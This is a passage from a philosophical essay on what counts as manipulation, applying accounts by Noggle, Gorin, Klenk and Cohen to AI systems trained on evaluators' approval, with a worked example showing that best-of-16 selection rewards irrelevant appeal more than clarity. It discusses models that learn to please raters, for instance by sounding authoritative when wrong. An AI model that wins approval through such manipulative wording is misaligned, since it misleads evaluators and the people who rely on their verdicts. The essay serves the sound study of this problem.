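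Renzo's account and others like it are ambiguous because "reasons" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether manipulators interfere with our response to moral or prudential reasons, and to the reasons we actually have or those we think we have. Maria's story might make an evaluator worse at judging whether the calls save money and better at judging whether the clinic owes its patients the calls. Without knowing which reasons count, we can't say whether the story has exploited the evaluator.

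### Whose standard counts

The word "faulty" raises a similar problem. People disagree about what is true, how frightening something is and which facts are relevant, so calling a belief, emotion or pattern of attention faulty requires choosing a standard. Noggle considered three in 1996: the standard of the person influenced, the correct standard if there is one, and the standard of the influencer.

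He rejected the first because influencers often don't know what their targets think is ideal, and so could never tell whether they were manipulating anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, adds that a person who is irrationally prone to guilt may regard her guilt as entirely proper, and a manipulator can exploit that. This leaves the other two candidates, and the same rewording can count as manipulation under one but not the other.

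Suppose that one missed appointment in 200 delays a serious diagnosis, though nobody at the clinic knows this. A nurse sincerely believes it is one in ten. She rewrites the argument around Maria to make the danger as vivid as she thinks it should be, and evaluators become far more worried than they should be. A consultant for the company that would make the calls believes that missed appointments are harmless. He writes a milder story than hers, hoping to frighten evaluators into agreeing. By luck, they end up about as worried as a risk of one in 200 warrants.

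By the influencer's standard, the consultant acts manipulatively because he is trying to give evaluators a fear he thinks is baseless. The nurse doesn't, because she thinks the fear she is trying to give them is fitting. Noggle chose this standard, and Mills's definition suggests the same one, since her manipulators know that their reasons are bad. Noggle compares manipulation to lying, which requires saying something you believe is false, so an honest person who says something false has not lied.

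Hanna favours the correct standard, which reverses the verdicts because the nurse has caused an unfitting fear and the consultant hasn't. *Manipulation and Influence* gives a historical reason to resist this standard. Scholars once honestly taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids. If causing false beliefs is enough for manipulation, those scholars were manipulating their apprentices. Noggle also doubted that every emotion has a correct standard, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

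Werner argues that judging manipulation by the influencer's own standard also has strange results. Noggle accepted that a racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't act manipulatively if he sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate. Werner imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group because he believes she ought to be fearful and unsure of herself. By his own standard, he is improving her. In a more extreme case, Egon believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves Egon, so he can never manipulate people as long as he is using them for his own ends. The more completely selfishness distorts someone's view of what is good for others, the less of his behavior counts as manipulation by this standard, even though we would normally expect selfish people to manipulate more than others do.

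The standard can also count people as manipulators when they aren't. Werner supposes that the principal, out of professional habit, is on one occasion more helpful and respectful to the student than he thinks she deserves. By his own standard he has led her astray, so his kindness counts as manipulation. It is less absurd to call the consultant a manipulator, since he set out to mislead. Even so, it seems odd to say he manipulated evaluators into a fear they ought to have had. It may be better to say he tried to manipulate them and failed.

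Noggle later suggested using both standards. He would consult the influencer's beliefs to decide whether someone was guilty of acting manipulatively, but thought a correct standard may be better for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors should use a certain technique. Werner objects that nothing then connects the two uses of the word. He also doubts that the influencer's standard can guide even a conscientious person. The nurse might ask what she would want to feel if she were judging the argument, but the answer may tell her little about what is good for the evaluator. If she instead asks what someone with the evaluator's values and duties should feel, she replaces her own standard with someone else's.

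However we define manipulation, the correct standard matters more than the influencer's to developers who train an AI system on evaluators' verdicts. The nurse's sincerity doesn't make the evaluators' fear accurate, and training would reward her wording anyway. The influencer's standard may not even apply to wording that training produced, because it is unclear whether the system has any view about what evaluators ought to feel. If it does, and its training rewarded only approval, that view might resemble Egon's.

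### Finding a fault without an answer key

The correct standard is hard to use, though, because it seems to require knowing the right answer. I can call the nurse's readers too frightened only because the example states the true risk. At a real clinic, perhaps nobody would know the risk. Developers need the evaluator to decide whether the clinic should make the calls because they don't know the answer themselves.

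Developers may infer manipulation merely from a verdict they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over *Phishing for Phools*, a book in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe various sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire complained that Akerlof and Shiller inferred manipulation from purchases they considered irrational, and that this showed contempt for poorer people's decisions. Whether or not she is right about the book, a developer who thinks "nobody sensible would have approved this, so the wording must have manipulated them" makes the inference she objects to.

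We can recognise some faults without knowing the right answer. For example, the smell of cookies is a poor reason to buy a house, whether or not the house is a good buy. An evaluator of the reminder-call argument can make several mistakes of this kind.

She can misread a number. The text gives the number of patients in every 100 who would miss their appointments even with calls, so developers can ask her for that number. If she answers 5, she has confused the reduction in missed appointments with the number that remain. Developers can check this against the text without deciding whether the clinic should make the calls.

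A judge can give weight to an irrelevant detail. If she accepts an argument that says Maria missed her appointment in March but rejects the same argument with the month changed to April, and nothing else about her judgment has changed, she has responded to something that can't matter. We can use this check on a model judge without settling whether models have emotions.

Her fear can also fail to respond to the size of the danger. Suppose she is equally afraid of a one in ten risk and a one in 200 risk of the same harm. We may not know how afraid she should be of either, but the same amount of fear is unlikely to be right for both.

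These checks answer part of the objection, but each fault needs further investigation before anyone blames the rewording, because evaluators make mistakes with plain texts too. Dowding and Oprea, in a 2024 paper on manipulation in politics and public policy, complain that many philosophical accounts leave out how far real people fall short of the rational ideal. If 30 evaluators in 100 misread the number in the convoluted draft and 20 in 100 misread it in the vivid version, the vivid version has left fewer of them with a false belief, even though some still misread it.

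The fault must also have affected the verdict. The calls cost £50 and prevent 5 missed appointments. An evaluator who wrongly thinks that only 5 patients would still miss their appointments will calculate that the calls prevent 15. If each missed appointment costs £30, she values the calls at £450 instead of £150, but they are worth more than they cost either way. If each costs £8, she values the calls at £120 instead of £40, so the misreading leads her to accept an argument she should reject.

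Relevance is harder to check than accuracy because it depends on the question. Maria's illness is irrelevant to whether the calls save the clinic money, but it may be among the most relevant facts in deciding whether the clinic should make them. Developers can often choose the question in advance without knowing its answer, and then tell evaluators to judge only that question. But when people disagree about which considerations matter, as they often do about moral questions, calling a detail irrelevant means taking a side in that disagreement.

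Passing the checks also doesn't show that an evaluator is free of faults. Two evaluators can read every number correctly, ignore the month and worry less about smaller risks, and still disagree about how much a one in 200 chance of a late diagnosis should worry a clinic. If Maria's story has moved one of them too far, these checks won't show which one.

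## The view that manipulation lies in how the rewriter chooses the wording

Someone may know why Maria's story is in the argument even when nobody can tell whether it has moved an evaluator too far. One writer might include it because she thinks evaluators are overlooking a real danger, and another because it wins more approval than anything else he has tried. Some philosophers think this difference determines whether the writer is manipulating anyone, because in their view manipulation depends on how a person chooses a means of influence, not on how it affects the target.

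The idea develops a remark by Claudia Mills, who wrote that manipulators judge arguments "not by their quality but by their efficacy". Mills took this to mean that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones. Gorin agrees with the remark but concludes from it that a manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

### Sound arguments used manipulatively

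Gorin supports this with two cases in which every argument is sound. In one, Trust Me, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months but doubts she will believe it. To earn her trust, he gives her sensible advice, persuades her with sound arguments, makes true claims she can easily check and criticises others for lying. Then he has to leave the country for good, so he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along, and that she could reasonably say so if she found his journal a year later. Yet he engaged her reasoning fully and left her with true beliefs. She even had good reason to trust him, because he was never going to get the chance to lie.

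In Gorin's example Global Warming, a presidential candidate named Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, but she can't win on that issue. She asks polling experts what matters most to voters and adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, whether or not she agrees with it. She argues persuasively for these positions, wins, and starts to carry out climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular positions may have been the correct ones. In that case, her voters had good reasons to vote for her, but Green gave them those reasons only because the positions were popular.

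These cases weaken the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. They do less to weaken the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because the man conceals his planned lie and Green plays down the policy she cares about most, so a defender of that view could say that the manipulation lies in the concealment. Another of Gorin's cases involves no concealment. An employee tries to get a rival for promotion, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. He drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of why. But he doesn't use sound arguments, and the view that manipulation induces a mistake can explain what he does to her.

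A better test would be someone who openly uses sound arguments only because they work. A barrister comes close, because everyone in court knows that she chose her arguments to win and would have argued the other side if it had hired her. Most people would not say that she manipulates the jury when she gives it a sound argument, which suggests that concealment explains at least part of our reaction to Green.

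### Tracking reasons and revealing them

In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. A persuader who realises halfway through her argument that it is unsound will typically stop, even if her listener hasn't noticed and is agreeing with her, because she wants him to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator has no such motive for stopping. The man in Trust Me would have stopped giving good advice if he had learned that his friend was gullible enough to believe the lie anyway.

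We can put the same question to the writer of the reminder-call argument. Suppose she discovers that a missed appointment wastes £8, not £30. If reasons guide what she writes, she will withdraw the argument or change its conclusion. Otherwise, she will ask only whether evaluators are likely to notice the error.

Gorin thinks a person can fail to track reasons in several ways. He may believe there is no good reason for what he wants someone else to do. He may believe there are good reasons but not be moved by them, like the man in Trust Me. Or he may want the other person to act because there are good reasons, but use a method that has nothing to do with them. Gorin calls this last kind paternalistic. His example is a doctor who frames the risks of a procedure so that her patient will choose it, because she believes it will help him. She would stop steering him toward it if she learned that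 it was useless, but not if she learned that he had misunderstood the risks, as long as he still agreed.

Klenk defines someone as acting manipulatively if he aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk imagines the manipulator thinking, perhaps unconsciously, that he would have chosen the method "even if it did not reveal your reasons". Klenk first called such influence careless, but later preferred "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care.

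In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what she has reason to do because she recognises the reason. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this too, so Klenk's account doesn't condemn Maria's story for being sad. He compares manipulation with bullshit as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. A liar wants people to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

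### The same text from two writers

Suppose two writers, Priya and Tom, each revise the convoluted draft into the clear version. Priya added "5 × £30 = £150" so that evaluators could check the saving. Tom tested several versions on a small group, found that this one won the most agreement, and would have used Maria's story if it had done better. On Klenk's account, Priya has clarified the argument and Tom has acted manipulatively, even though their texts are identical.

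This seems odd, because the multiplication helps an evaluator just as much no matter who wrote it. Learning what Tom had done should not change her verdict, but it would give her a reason to read his next argument more carefully. If a missed appointment wasted only £8, Priya would still show the total, as she usually does, and the evaluator would see that the calls lose money. Tom would test his versions again and probably find that evaluators preferred one without a total.

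In Gorin's example of a flatterer, Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said the same if he had thought she was incompetent, so his praise gives Lucinda no information about her work. An evaluator is in a similar position with any claim of Tom's that she can't check, such as the figure of £30. Trust Me warns that a run of sound arguments may also lead her to stop checking.

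### Systems without intentions

Unlike Priya and Tom, an AI system may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. Noggle's trickery account requires an intention to lead someone astray, so on that account a system without intentions could not manipulate anyone. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) counts this against the trickery account because he thinks manipulation can emerge from a system's automated behaviour.

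Many definitions in AI research still refer to intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines harmful manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in people's judgment, often while obscuring the influencer's intentions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns researchers to use such language carefully. For instance, to show that an agent deceived someone, experimenters have to establish both that it misled the person and that it privately had an accurate picture of the facts.

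One solution, which *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests, is to impute an intention to an AI system from the aims of its designers, its users or the product, or from its foreseeable effects. These sources can conflict. A developer may want an AI system to explain things clearly, and reward it for evaluators' approval because approval is easy to measure. Her aim is innocent, but she could have foreseen that the system would learn to please evaluators in ways other than explaining clearly.

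Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. It has intent, as they define it, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective, which they say is not a claim about whether the system has a mind. They argue that language models trained on human approval probably have an incentive to win it "by any means possible", and cite a suggestion that models often sound authoritative when they are wrong because that tone helps wrong answers win approval from human raters.

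An incentive alone doesn't show that a system acts on it, and there is no agreed way to measure intent. But Carroll and colleagues see a problem with leaving intent out of a definition. A system trying out behaviours during training might come across a covert and harmful one that its objective happens to reward. If the system doesn't behave this way consistently, the behaviour looks more like an accident than manipulation.

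Klenk replaces intentions with functions. The "watch next video" option on a website has a function, perhaps to keep people watching, and Klenk counts the option as manipulative if revealing reasons is not its function. *Rethinking Manipulation* adds that a website's design can have a function that no individual or group intended. In one of Klenk's examples, software shows visitors several designs and automatically adopts the "winning" one. The website's owner may want only to increase sales, not to trick anybody. If the winning design tricks people, Klenk thinks the owner may still have acted manipulatively, because he was indifferent to how the design worked.

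Selection of this kind also addresses the worry that a wording may be accidental. If an AI system writes 16 versions of an argument and one of them mentions Maria, her appearance may be chance. If software then keeps that version because evaluators rated it highest, her presence in the final text is no longer chance.

Carroll and colleagues report a test for agency that fits this case. A system passes if it would change its behaviour in response to a change in how its actions affect the world. If evaluators stopped responding to sad stories, the same selection procedure would keep a different version, so the procedure as a whole passes, even if no part of it wants anything. A trained model, however, might go on producing sad stories until its developers retrained it. We may have to look at its training as well as its present behaviour to find out why it writes as it does.

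Klenk wrote in 2024 as if optimising language models for influence lay in the future. But Carroll and colleagues had already described developers fine-tuning models to maximise people's approval, which is close to optimising for influence.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

A calculation shows the effect that choosing wordings by approval can have. Suppose an AI system writes 16 rewordings of the reminder-call argument, and evaluators rate how convincing each one is on a ten-point scale. The ratings differ only because some versions are easier to understand and some have more irrelevant appeal, such as a pleasant rhythm or a confident tone. Assume that both effects follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, so a version's clarity does not predict its irrelevant appeal. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 0.3 points for the effect of clarity and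 0.4 points for the effect of irrelevant appeal.

When effects are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. Here the sum is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the ratings as a whole have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version should score about 1.77 × 0.5 = 0.88 points more than an average one.

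Each effect contributes to that gain in proportion to its variance. Irrelevant appeal contributes about 0.57 points (0.16/0.25, or 64%), and comprehension contributes the other 0.32.

Selection favours whichever effect varies more because a version has to be unusual to win. If all 16 versions were equally easy to understand, clarity couldn't help any of them win, however much evaluators valued it. The same happens to a lesser degree when the versions differ less in clarity than in irrelevant appeal. The standard deviation for irrelevant appeal is only a third larger than the one for comprehension, but irrelevant appeal contributes nearly twice as much to the winner's lead.

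Changing the assumptions or the selection rule gives these average gains in rating points:

| Which version the developers keep | Gain from comprehension | Gain from irrelevant appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rated of 16 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Highest rated of 100 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Highest rated of 16, if irrelevant appeal varied by only 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Easiest to understand of 16 | 0.53 | 0 |

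Writing more versions increases the winner's gains in clarity and irrelevant appeal in the same proportion. Making the versions more alike in irrelevant appeal improves the winner's clarity almost as much as writing 100 versions does, and cuts its gain in irrelevant appeal by about two thirds. If developers could measure comprehension directly and select for it, the winner would be clearer still and, on average, have no more irrelevant appeal than the other versions.

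The numbers are invented, and real ratings would be messier. A clear text may also have a pleasant rhythm, in which case the two effects aren't independent. More importantly, the example assumes that evaluators rate an argument higher when they understand it better, which should be true if the argument is good. But if a missed appointment wastes only £8, evaluators who understand the argument will see that the calls lose money and will rate it lower. With the same spreads, the winner then gains 0.57 points from irrelevant appeal and 0.32 from being harder to understand than average. Gorin's persuader would abandon the argument in this case, whereas selection by approval makes it more obscure.

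### Whether selection for approval amounts to indifference

The phrase "selected because it raised approval" fits Klenk's account well. His test is whether the rewriter would have chosen the same wording if it had revealed no reasons. When only the ratings count, the rewriter would have chosen it anyway, as long as the ratings stayed the same.

If evaluators approved only of what they understood, they would give a low rating to a wording that revealed no reasons, and the highest-rated version of a sound argument would also be the clearest. Klenk considers a similar case, in which you can influence the perfectly logical Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. He thinks you could still manipulate Spock, because you might value the proofs only for their effect. He may be right about your character, but developers have less to fear from selecting wordings by such ratings as long as the arguments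 are sound.

The developer who rewards approval because she takes it for a sign of clarity is a harder case. She cares whether evaluators see the reasons, but her procedure selects for approval without checking whether they do. If she also discards every version that evaluators misunderstand, selection depends partly on whether the wording reveals reasons. A better stand-in for indifference would therefore be "selected because it raised approval, with no check on whether evaluators understood it". Even this is a matter of degree, since comprehension accounts for 36% of the gain in the example, whereas Klenk holds that an action either is manipulative or isn't.

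### What the evaluator can't see

An evaluator who has only the text can't tell Priya's version from Tom's. Klenk accepts this and thinks it is true of manipulation generally. His example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could belong to a manipulative guilt trip or to a harmless conversation. He doubts that software could detect manipulation from the words alone.

He suggests investigating the choice by asking what the designers would otherwise have done. His example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users messages reminding them to be mindful. Would its designers have chosen these messages if the messages had not revealed reasons for being mindful? On his definition, the messages are manipulative if the answer is yes. (The paper reverses the answers, apparently by mistake.) Designers may not know their motives or admit them. Developers of an AI system are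 sometimes better placed to answer, because they can record which versions they compared, how evaluators rated them and what rule they used to choose one. But the evaluator can't see these records unless the developers show her, so the process view is more useful for auditing an AI system than for reading its output.

Another objection is that a rewriter who chooses indifferently may still produce the clearest wording, as Tom did. Klenk replies that calling an influence manipulative doesn't mean it is wrong. He thinks parents often manipulate small children, and that there may be nothing wrong with that. He gives the same reply to the complaint that his account counts much ordinary selling as manipulative. His account would also count the barrister as manipulative if she would have used any argument that worked.

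The reply is consistent, but it makes the word less useful to developers. If "manipulative" covers Tom's clear version, they can't discount an evaluator's agreement just because the wording was manipulative, and would still have to find out how the wording affected her. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) draws a helpful distinction between acting manipulatively and being manipulated. He argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions, and that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. The belief involved can even be true. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. Klenk says that if she really had been, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it. It is less clear that an evaluator who checked Tom's multiplication has grounds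 for complaint.

A well-meaning writer can still mislead, because she may care only that evaluators reach the right verdict. If she believes that reminder calls save lives, she might use Maria's story because it works. Klenk would class this writer with a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants what is good for them but doesn't choose the arrangement to show them why it is good. Klenk rejects the alternative of defining manipulation by indifference to the outcome. He argues that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine need not care about the aims of everyone who reads it. That seems right if the marketer would list only real benefits. If he would have printed anything that sold the medicine, the poster is manipulative by Klenk's own test.

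By contrast, the nurse who sincerely overestimates the danger of missed appointments chose Maria's story to help evaluators see that danger. Klenk says that someone who cares about the process doesn't seem manipulative, which suggests that this nurse misled the evaluators without manipulating them.

Klenk's formal definition in *Interpersonal Manipulation* may be stricter. It counts influence as manipulative if the method doesn't reveal reasons, or if the influencer would have used the same method even if it hadn't revealed them. The nurse could therefore be guilty, because her story gave evaluators a false picture. Elsewhere in the paper, Klenk writes as though manipulation requires both conditions. That would excuse the nurse, but it would also excuse a politician whom he wants to count as a manipulator. She doesn't care about the environment at all but wins votes with good arguments for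 protecting it, and those arguments do reveal reasons.

Whichever reading he intends, an audit of the nurse's motives alone would not reveal that her story had misled evaluators.

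## The view that there is no sharp line and no neutral wording

The nurse meant well but misled her evaluators, while Tom cared only about approval but gave his evaluators a clear argument. Tom is the manipulator if manipulation depends on motives, and the nurse is if it depends on effects. Some philosophers think that disputes like this can't be settled, because manipulation has no definition to discover.

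According to Barnhill, Felicia Ackerman considered several definitions of manipulation in 1995, found counterexamples to all of them, and wondered whether the concept is "combinatorially vague". She meant that many conditions bear on whether something is manipulation, but no sharp line separates the combinations of conditions that are necessary or sufficient from those that aren't. She listed 16 conditions, including shrewdness, ulterior motives, leaving out information, playing on non-rational impulses and making it awkward to say no.

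A short definition is hard to find because, in Barnhill's own examples, similar methods count as manipulation in one setting but not necessarily in another. She thinks that the homeowner with the cookies manipulates buyers, but that a bakery doesn't manipulate passers-by when it puts fresh cookies in an open window. A nurse manipulates a stubborn patient if she flirts with him to get him to take his heart medicine, but someone who flirts while asking for a date need not be manipulating anyone.

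Cohen argues that we need an intuitive grasp of manipulation to know which details of a setting matter. In one of his examples, David hopes that Dina will go to a party and bring a friend he wants to meet. Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully describes some guests who could help her career. Cohen doesn't think this is manipulation, because David has given a good answer to her question. In a second version, David raises the subject himself, knowing that Dina is interested in him and may read more into the suggestion. Cohen thinks this is manipulation, although David's reasons are just as good and his ulterior motive is the same. Similarly, if the developer of a clinic's AI system also sold reminder calls, the clinic would probably mind less if the system recommended them when asked than if it kept bringing them up.

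Another of Cohen's cases is a problem for the view that manipulators don't care about reasons. Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice because it is excellent, and plans to follow it himself. But Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks in a flat voice to hide his enthusiasm. Cohen says Michael is acting manipulatively, even though he is only trying to stop her irrational habit from making her reject good advice.

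Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Cases have different combinations of features, none of which is necessary, and a case is more typical the more of them it has. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), he argues that we recognise manipulation through a metaphor in which one person operates another like a machine. As an influence gradually changes, it passes a threshold at which people start to see it this way.

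Failing to find a definition doesn't prove that there isn't one, and Cohen says he aims less to refute existing definitions than to show where they run into difficulty. Barnhill finds Ackerman's view "tempting" and jokes that she will fall back on it when someone produces seventeen counterexamples to her own definition. Her joke illustrates a weakness in Ackerman's view, which is very hard to prove wrong because it expects every definition to have counterexamples.

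Some evidence suggests that ordinary people find the boundary blurred too. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues collected the views of 164 people in the UK on 42 techniques of influence, and found that some techniques fitted both persuasion and manipulation. Participants also saw the manipulative and coercive techniques as overt and the persuasive ones as covert, the opposite of what the covert view predicts. But people can be unsure how to apply a word even when it has a precise definition, as they once were about whether whales are fish.

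### Grading the four versions

Cohen gives ten criteria, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six features from his book, which we can use to grade the reminder-call versions. The grades depend partly on who wrote each version and why. Suppose that the convoluted draft is simply a first attempt, and that Priya wrote the clear version so that evaluators could check the saving. The writer of the emphatic version put "by a quarter" first because it sounds impressive, and the writer of the vivid version invented Maria because sad stories win approval. The grades might then be:

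| Feature | Convoluted | Clear | Emphatic | Vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to operate the evaluator like a machine | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Getting into her head | None | Some | Some | Strong |
| Exploiting her vulnerabilities | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Lack of transparency | None | Some | Some | Strong |
| Unwanted effects on her | None | None | None | Some |
| Departure from what the situation leads her to expect | None | None | None | Strong |

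The clear version has some of the second feature because Priya had to imagine where a reader would get lost, as a good teacher does. It also has some of the fourth because readers don't see the editing. The vivid version departs strongly from expectations because few people expect a cancer story in a comparison of costs, though they might expect one in a charity appeal.

If Tom had written the clear version, its grade for intent would rise from "none" to "some" and its other grades could stay the same. His indifference would count against him, as Klenk thinks it should, but the text would still be far from a typical case of manipulation.

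These four versions are easy to rank because every feature either stays the same or increases from the draft to the clear version, then to the emphatic one, then to the vivid one. Other comparisons are harder. In the £8 case, suppose one writer kept the draft convoluted to hide that the calls lose money, while another wrote a vivid version about a real patient and openly said that he included her to move people. The draft is less transparent, but the story plays more on emotion and is more surprising in a financial argument. Which is more manipulative depends on how much each feature counts. Cohen says we perceive which combinations of features are manipulative, but this doesn't help when two people perceive the same text differently.

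A low grade also doesn't mean that a version is good. The convoluted draft has the lowest grades in the table but is harder to check than the clear version, so a developer who kept the least manipulative wording would keep the worse one. Using a version with a high grade isn't necessarily wrong, either. *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, by Cohen, argues that manipulation is not wrong or even bad in itself, partly because it so often helps people cooperate and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail.

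### Judging an influence without defining manipulation

Ackerman and Cohen doubt that a definition is possible. Other philosophers and lawyers argue, more practically, that we can often manage without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples. Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Barnhill recommended in 2022 that, for many practical purposes, we find the specific feature that makes people complain of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, for which he thinks an approximate definition is enough. These three positions are compatible with Noggle's definition, or another, turning out to be right.

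Two developers who disagree about whether the vivid version is manipulative could follow Barnhill's advice and ask whether Maria exists, whether her story makes evaluators overestimate how often a missed appointment is fatal, and whether it distracts them from the figures. They could answer the first question from the clinic's records and investigate the other two by questioning evaluators.

Leaving "manipulation" undefined is risky. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who disagree about what the word means may argue past each other without realising it. D'Ambrosio describes a similar problem in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*. When he proposed a definition of manipulative speech, audiences and reviewers often objected that what he had defined wasn't manipulation, and offered their own definitions. The practical approach avoids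 much of this, because the developers can agree that Maria is invented even if they disagree about whether to call that manipulation.

It can still miss problems that arise only when features occur together. For example, an invented patient is harmless if the text says she is hypothetical, and a text about a real patient needn't say she is real, but inventing a patient without saying so is a problem.

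The developers also need a way to decide which features are a problem. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) objects to manipulation on the grounds that it fails to respect people's dignity and autonomy, and that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are directly at stake. The first reason could apply to an evaluator, but the second hardly does, because she loses nothing if the clinic wastes its money. The clinic loses, and its managers may never have read the argument. Developers who look only for harm to the evaluator would therefore overlook the people who rely on her verdict.

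### Something has to come first

If developers look for suspicious features, they will find some in every wording. Cohen gives the example of "Go on, do as you said!", which can be an order, a plea or a cynical remark to someone who can't do it. Listeners can't tell which it is from the words alone, so they rely on things like tone. Cohen argues that if every influence of this kind bypassed reason and was therefore manipulative, all language would be manipulation.

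Single words can also steer people. Barnhill repeats Robert Goodin's example of the United States renaming its War Department the Department of Defense. "Defense" presupposes that someone is threatening the country, and people may accept this without question because nobody has said it outright. But the old name wasn't neutral either, since it suggested the department exists to fight wars.

Nudges are subtle changes to how a choice is presented, meant to improve people's decisions. Some of their defenders argue that since some influence of this kind is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a doctor has to state the risk of an operation as a rate of deaths or of survivals, and if she gives both, one must come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. By this reasoning, Dr Rasmussin's deliberate choice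 of the death rate was no worse than mentioning it at random would have been.

In the encyclopedia's reply, a subway car is so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones, on his way to a job interview, notices a rival for the job in the same car. He deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove.

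The reply shows that a deliberate influence isn't innocent just because some influence was unavoidable. It doesn't show that choosing deliberately is wrong. If a passenger is about to fall against either a child or a wall, he should choose the wall. Similarly, a writer who knows that one order of sentences confuses people should use another. Jones is at fault because of what he was trying to do to his rival, and Dr Rasmussin can be criticized for the same reason.

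The subway car also suggests a difference between a single choice and many. Suppose 70 evaluators in 100 accept the reminder-call argument when the writer says that calls cut missed appointments "by a quarter", but only 50 accept it when the writer says that calls raise attendance "by 6%". Both phrases describe the same change, because if missed appointments fall from 20 to 15 in every 100, attendance rises from 80 to 85. A writer who tossed a coin to choose the phrase would win agreement from 60 evaluators in 100 on average, while one who always chose the more successful phrase would win it from 70.

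Wordings chosen by accident push people in different directions, but an AI system whose training rewards approval would tend to push every evaluator towards acceptance, whether the argument is good or bad. The claim that some influence is inevitable is therefore a much weaker defence for a system that writes thousands of recommendations than for a doctor who has to say something to one patient.

### Comparing wordings without a neutral one

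The coin-tosser's 60 is not a neutral baseline, because it depends on which wordings are averaged. Measured against 60, "by a quarter" gained 10 acceptances and "by 6%" lost 10. Suppose that a third version says "5 more patients in every 100 attend", and 54 evaluators in 100 accept it. The average across the three versions is then 58, and "by a quarter" now seems to have gained 12, although neither the phrase nor its readers have changed.

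The numbered list of premises is a better candidate for a neutral version because it leaves out stories and repetition. But evaluators would still react to its wording. It gives the number of missed appointments instead of kept ones and puts the benefit of the calls before their cost. It also uses "wastes" for the £30 per missed appointment, where the convoluted draft uses "costs". "Wastes" suggests that the staff did nothing useful with the time.

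If no wording is neutral, developers can't measure how far a wording moved the evaluator from the neutral version, but they can still compare the effects of two wordings. In the example, "by a quarter" gets 20 more acceptances in 100 than "by 6%", whatever baseline they choose. This difference doesn't show whether "by a quarter" made evaluators too favourable or "by 6%" made them too sceptical, and comparing more wordings would not settle this by itself.

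A better question is which wording better serves the evaluator's judgment, and by what standard. Suppose the standard is that she should accept the calls at clinics where they pay for themselves and reject them elsewhere. At a second clinic, the calls would cut missed appointments only from 4 to 3 in every 100 and would lose money. Missed appointments would fall "by a quarter" at both clinics, so that phrase can't help her tell them apart. Attendance at the second clinic would rise from 96 to 97 in every 100, or about 1%, compared with 6% at the first. By this standard, the attendance figure is the better of the two, even though it wins less agreement at the first clinic. "5 more patients in every 100" is better still, because she can multiply 5 by £30 and compare the result with the cost.

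The ranking can reverse for a different question. If a manager wants to know what share of her clinic's missed appointments the calls would prevent, the answer is a quarter at both clinics, but the attendance figures would wrongly suggest that the calls work six times as well at the first. Developers therefore have to decide what the evaluator is judging before they can say which wording helps her judge it.

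## When greater clarity justifies greater agreement

Once developers have decided what an evaluator is judging, making the argument clearer seems the safest way to help her judge it, because she can then see the premises and inferences it already contained. If she accepts the reminder calls only after seeing the £150 saving written out, she has accepted them for the reason the AI system gave.

Clarity also helps evaluators reject arguments. If a missed appointment wastes only £8 and the conclusion stays the same, evaluators who read the clear version will see that the £40 saving is less than the £50 cost. Maria's story doesn't help them see this, because it is equally sad whether a missed appointment wastes £8 or £30.

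This defence of clarity works only if the clearer text still makes the same argument and evaluators agree with it more because they understand it better, and neither is always true.

### Fewer readings

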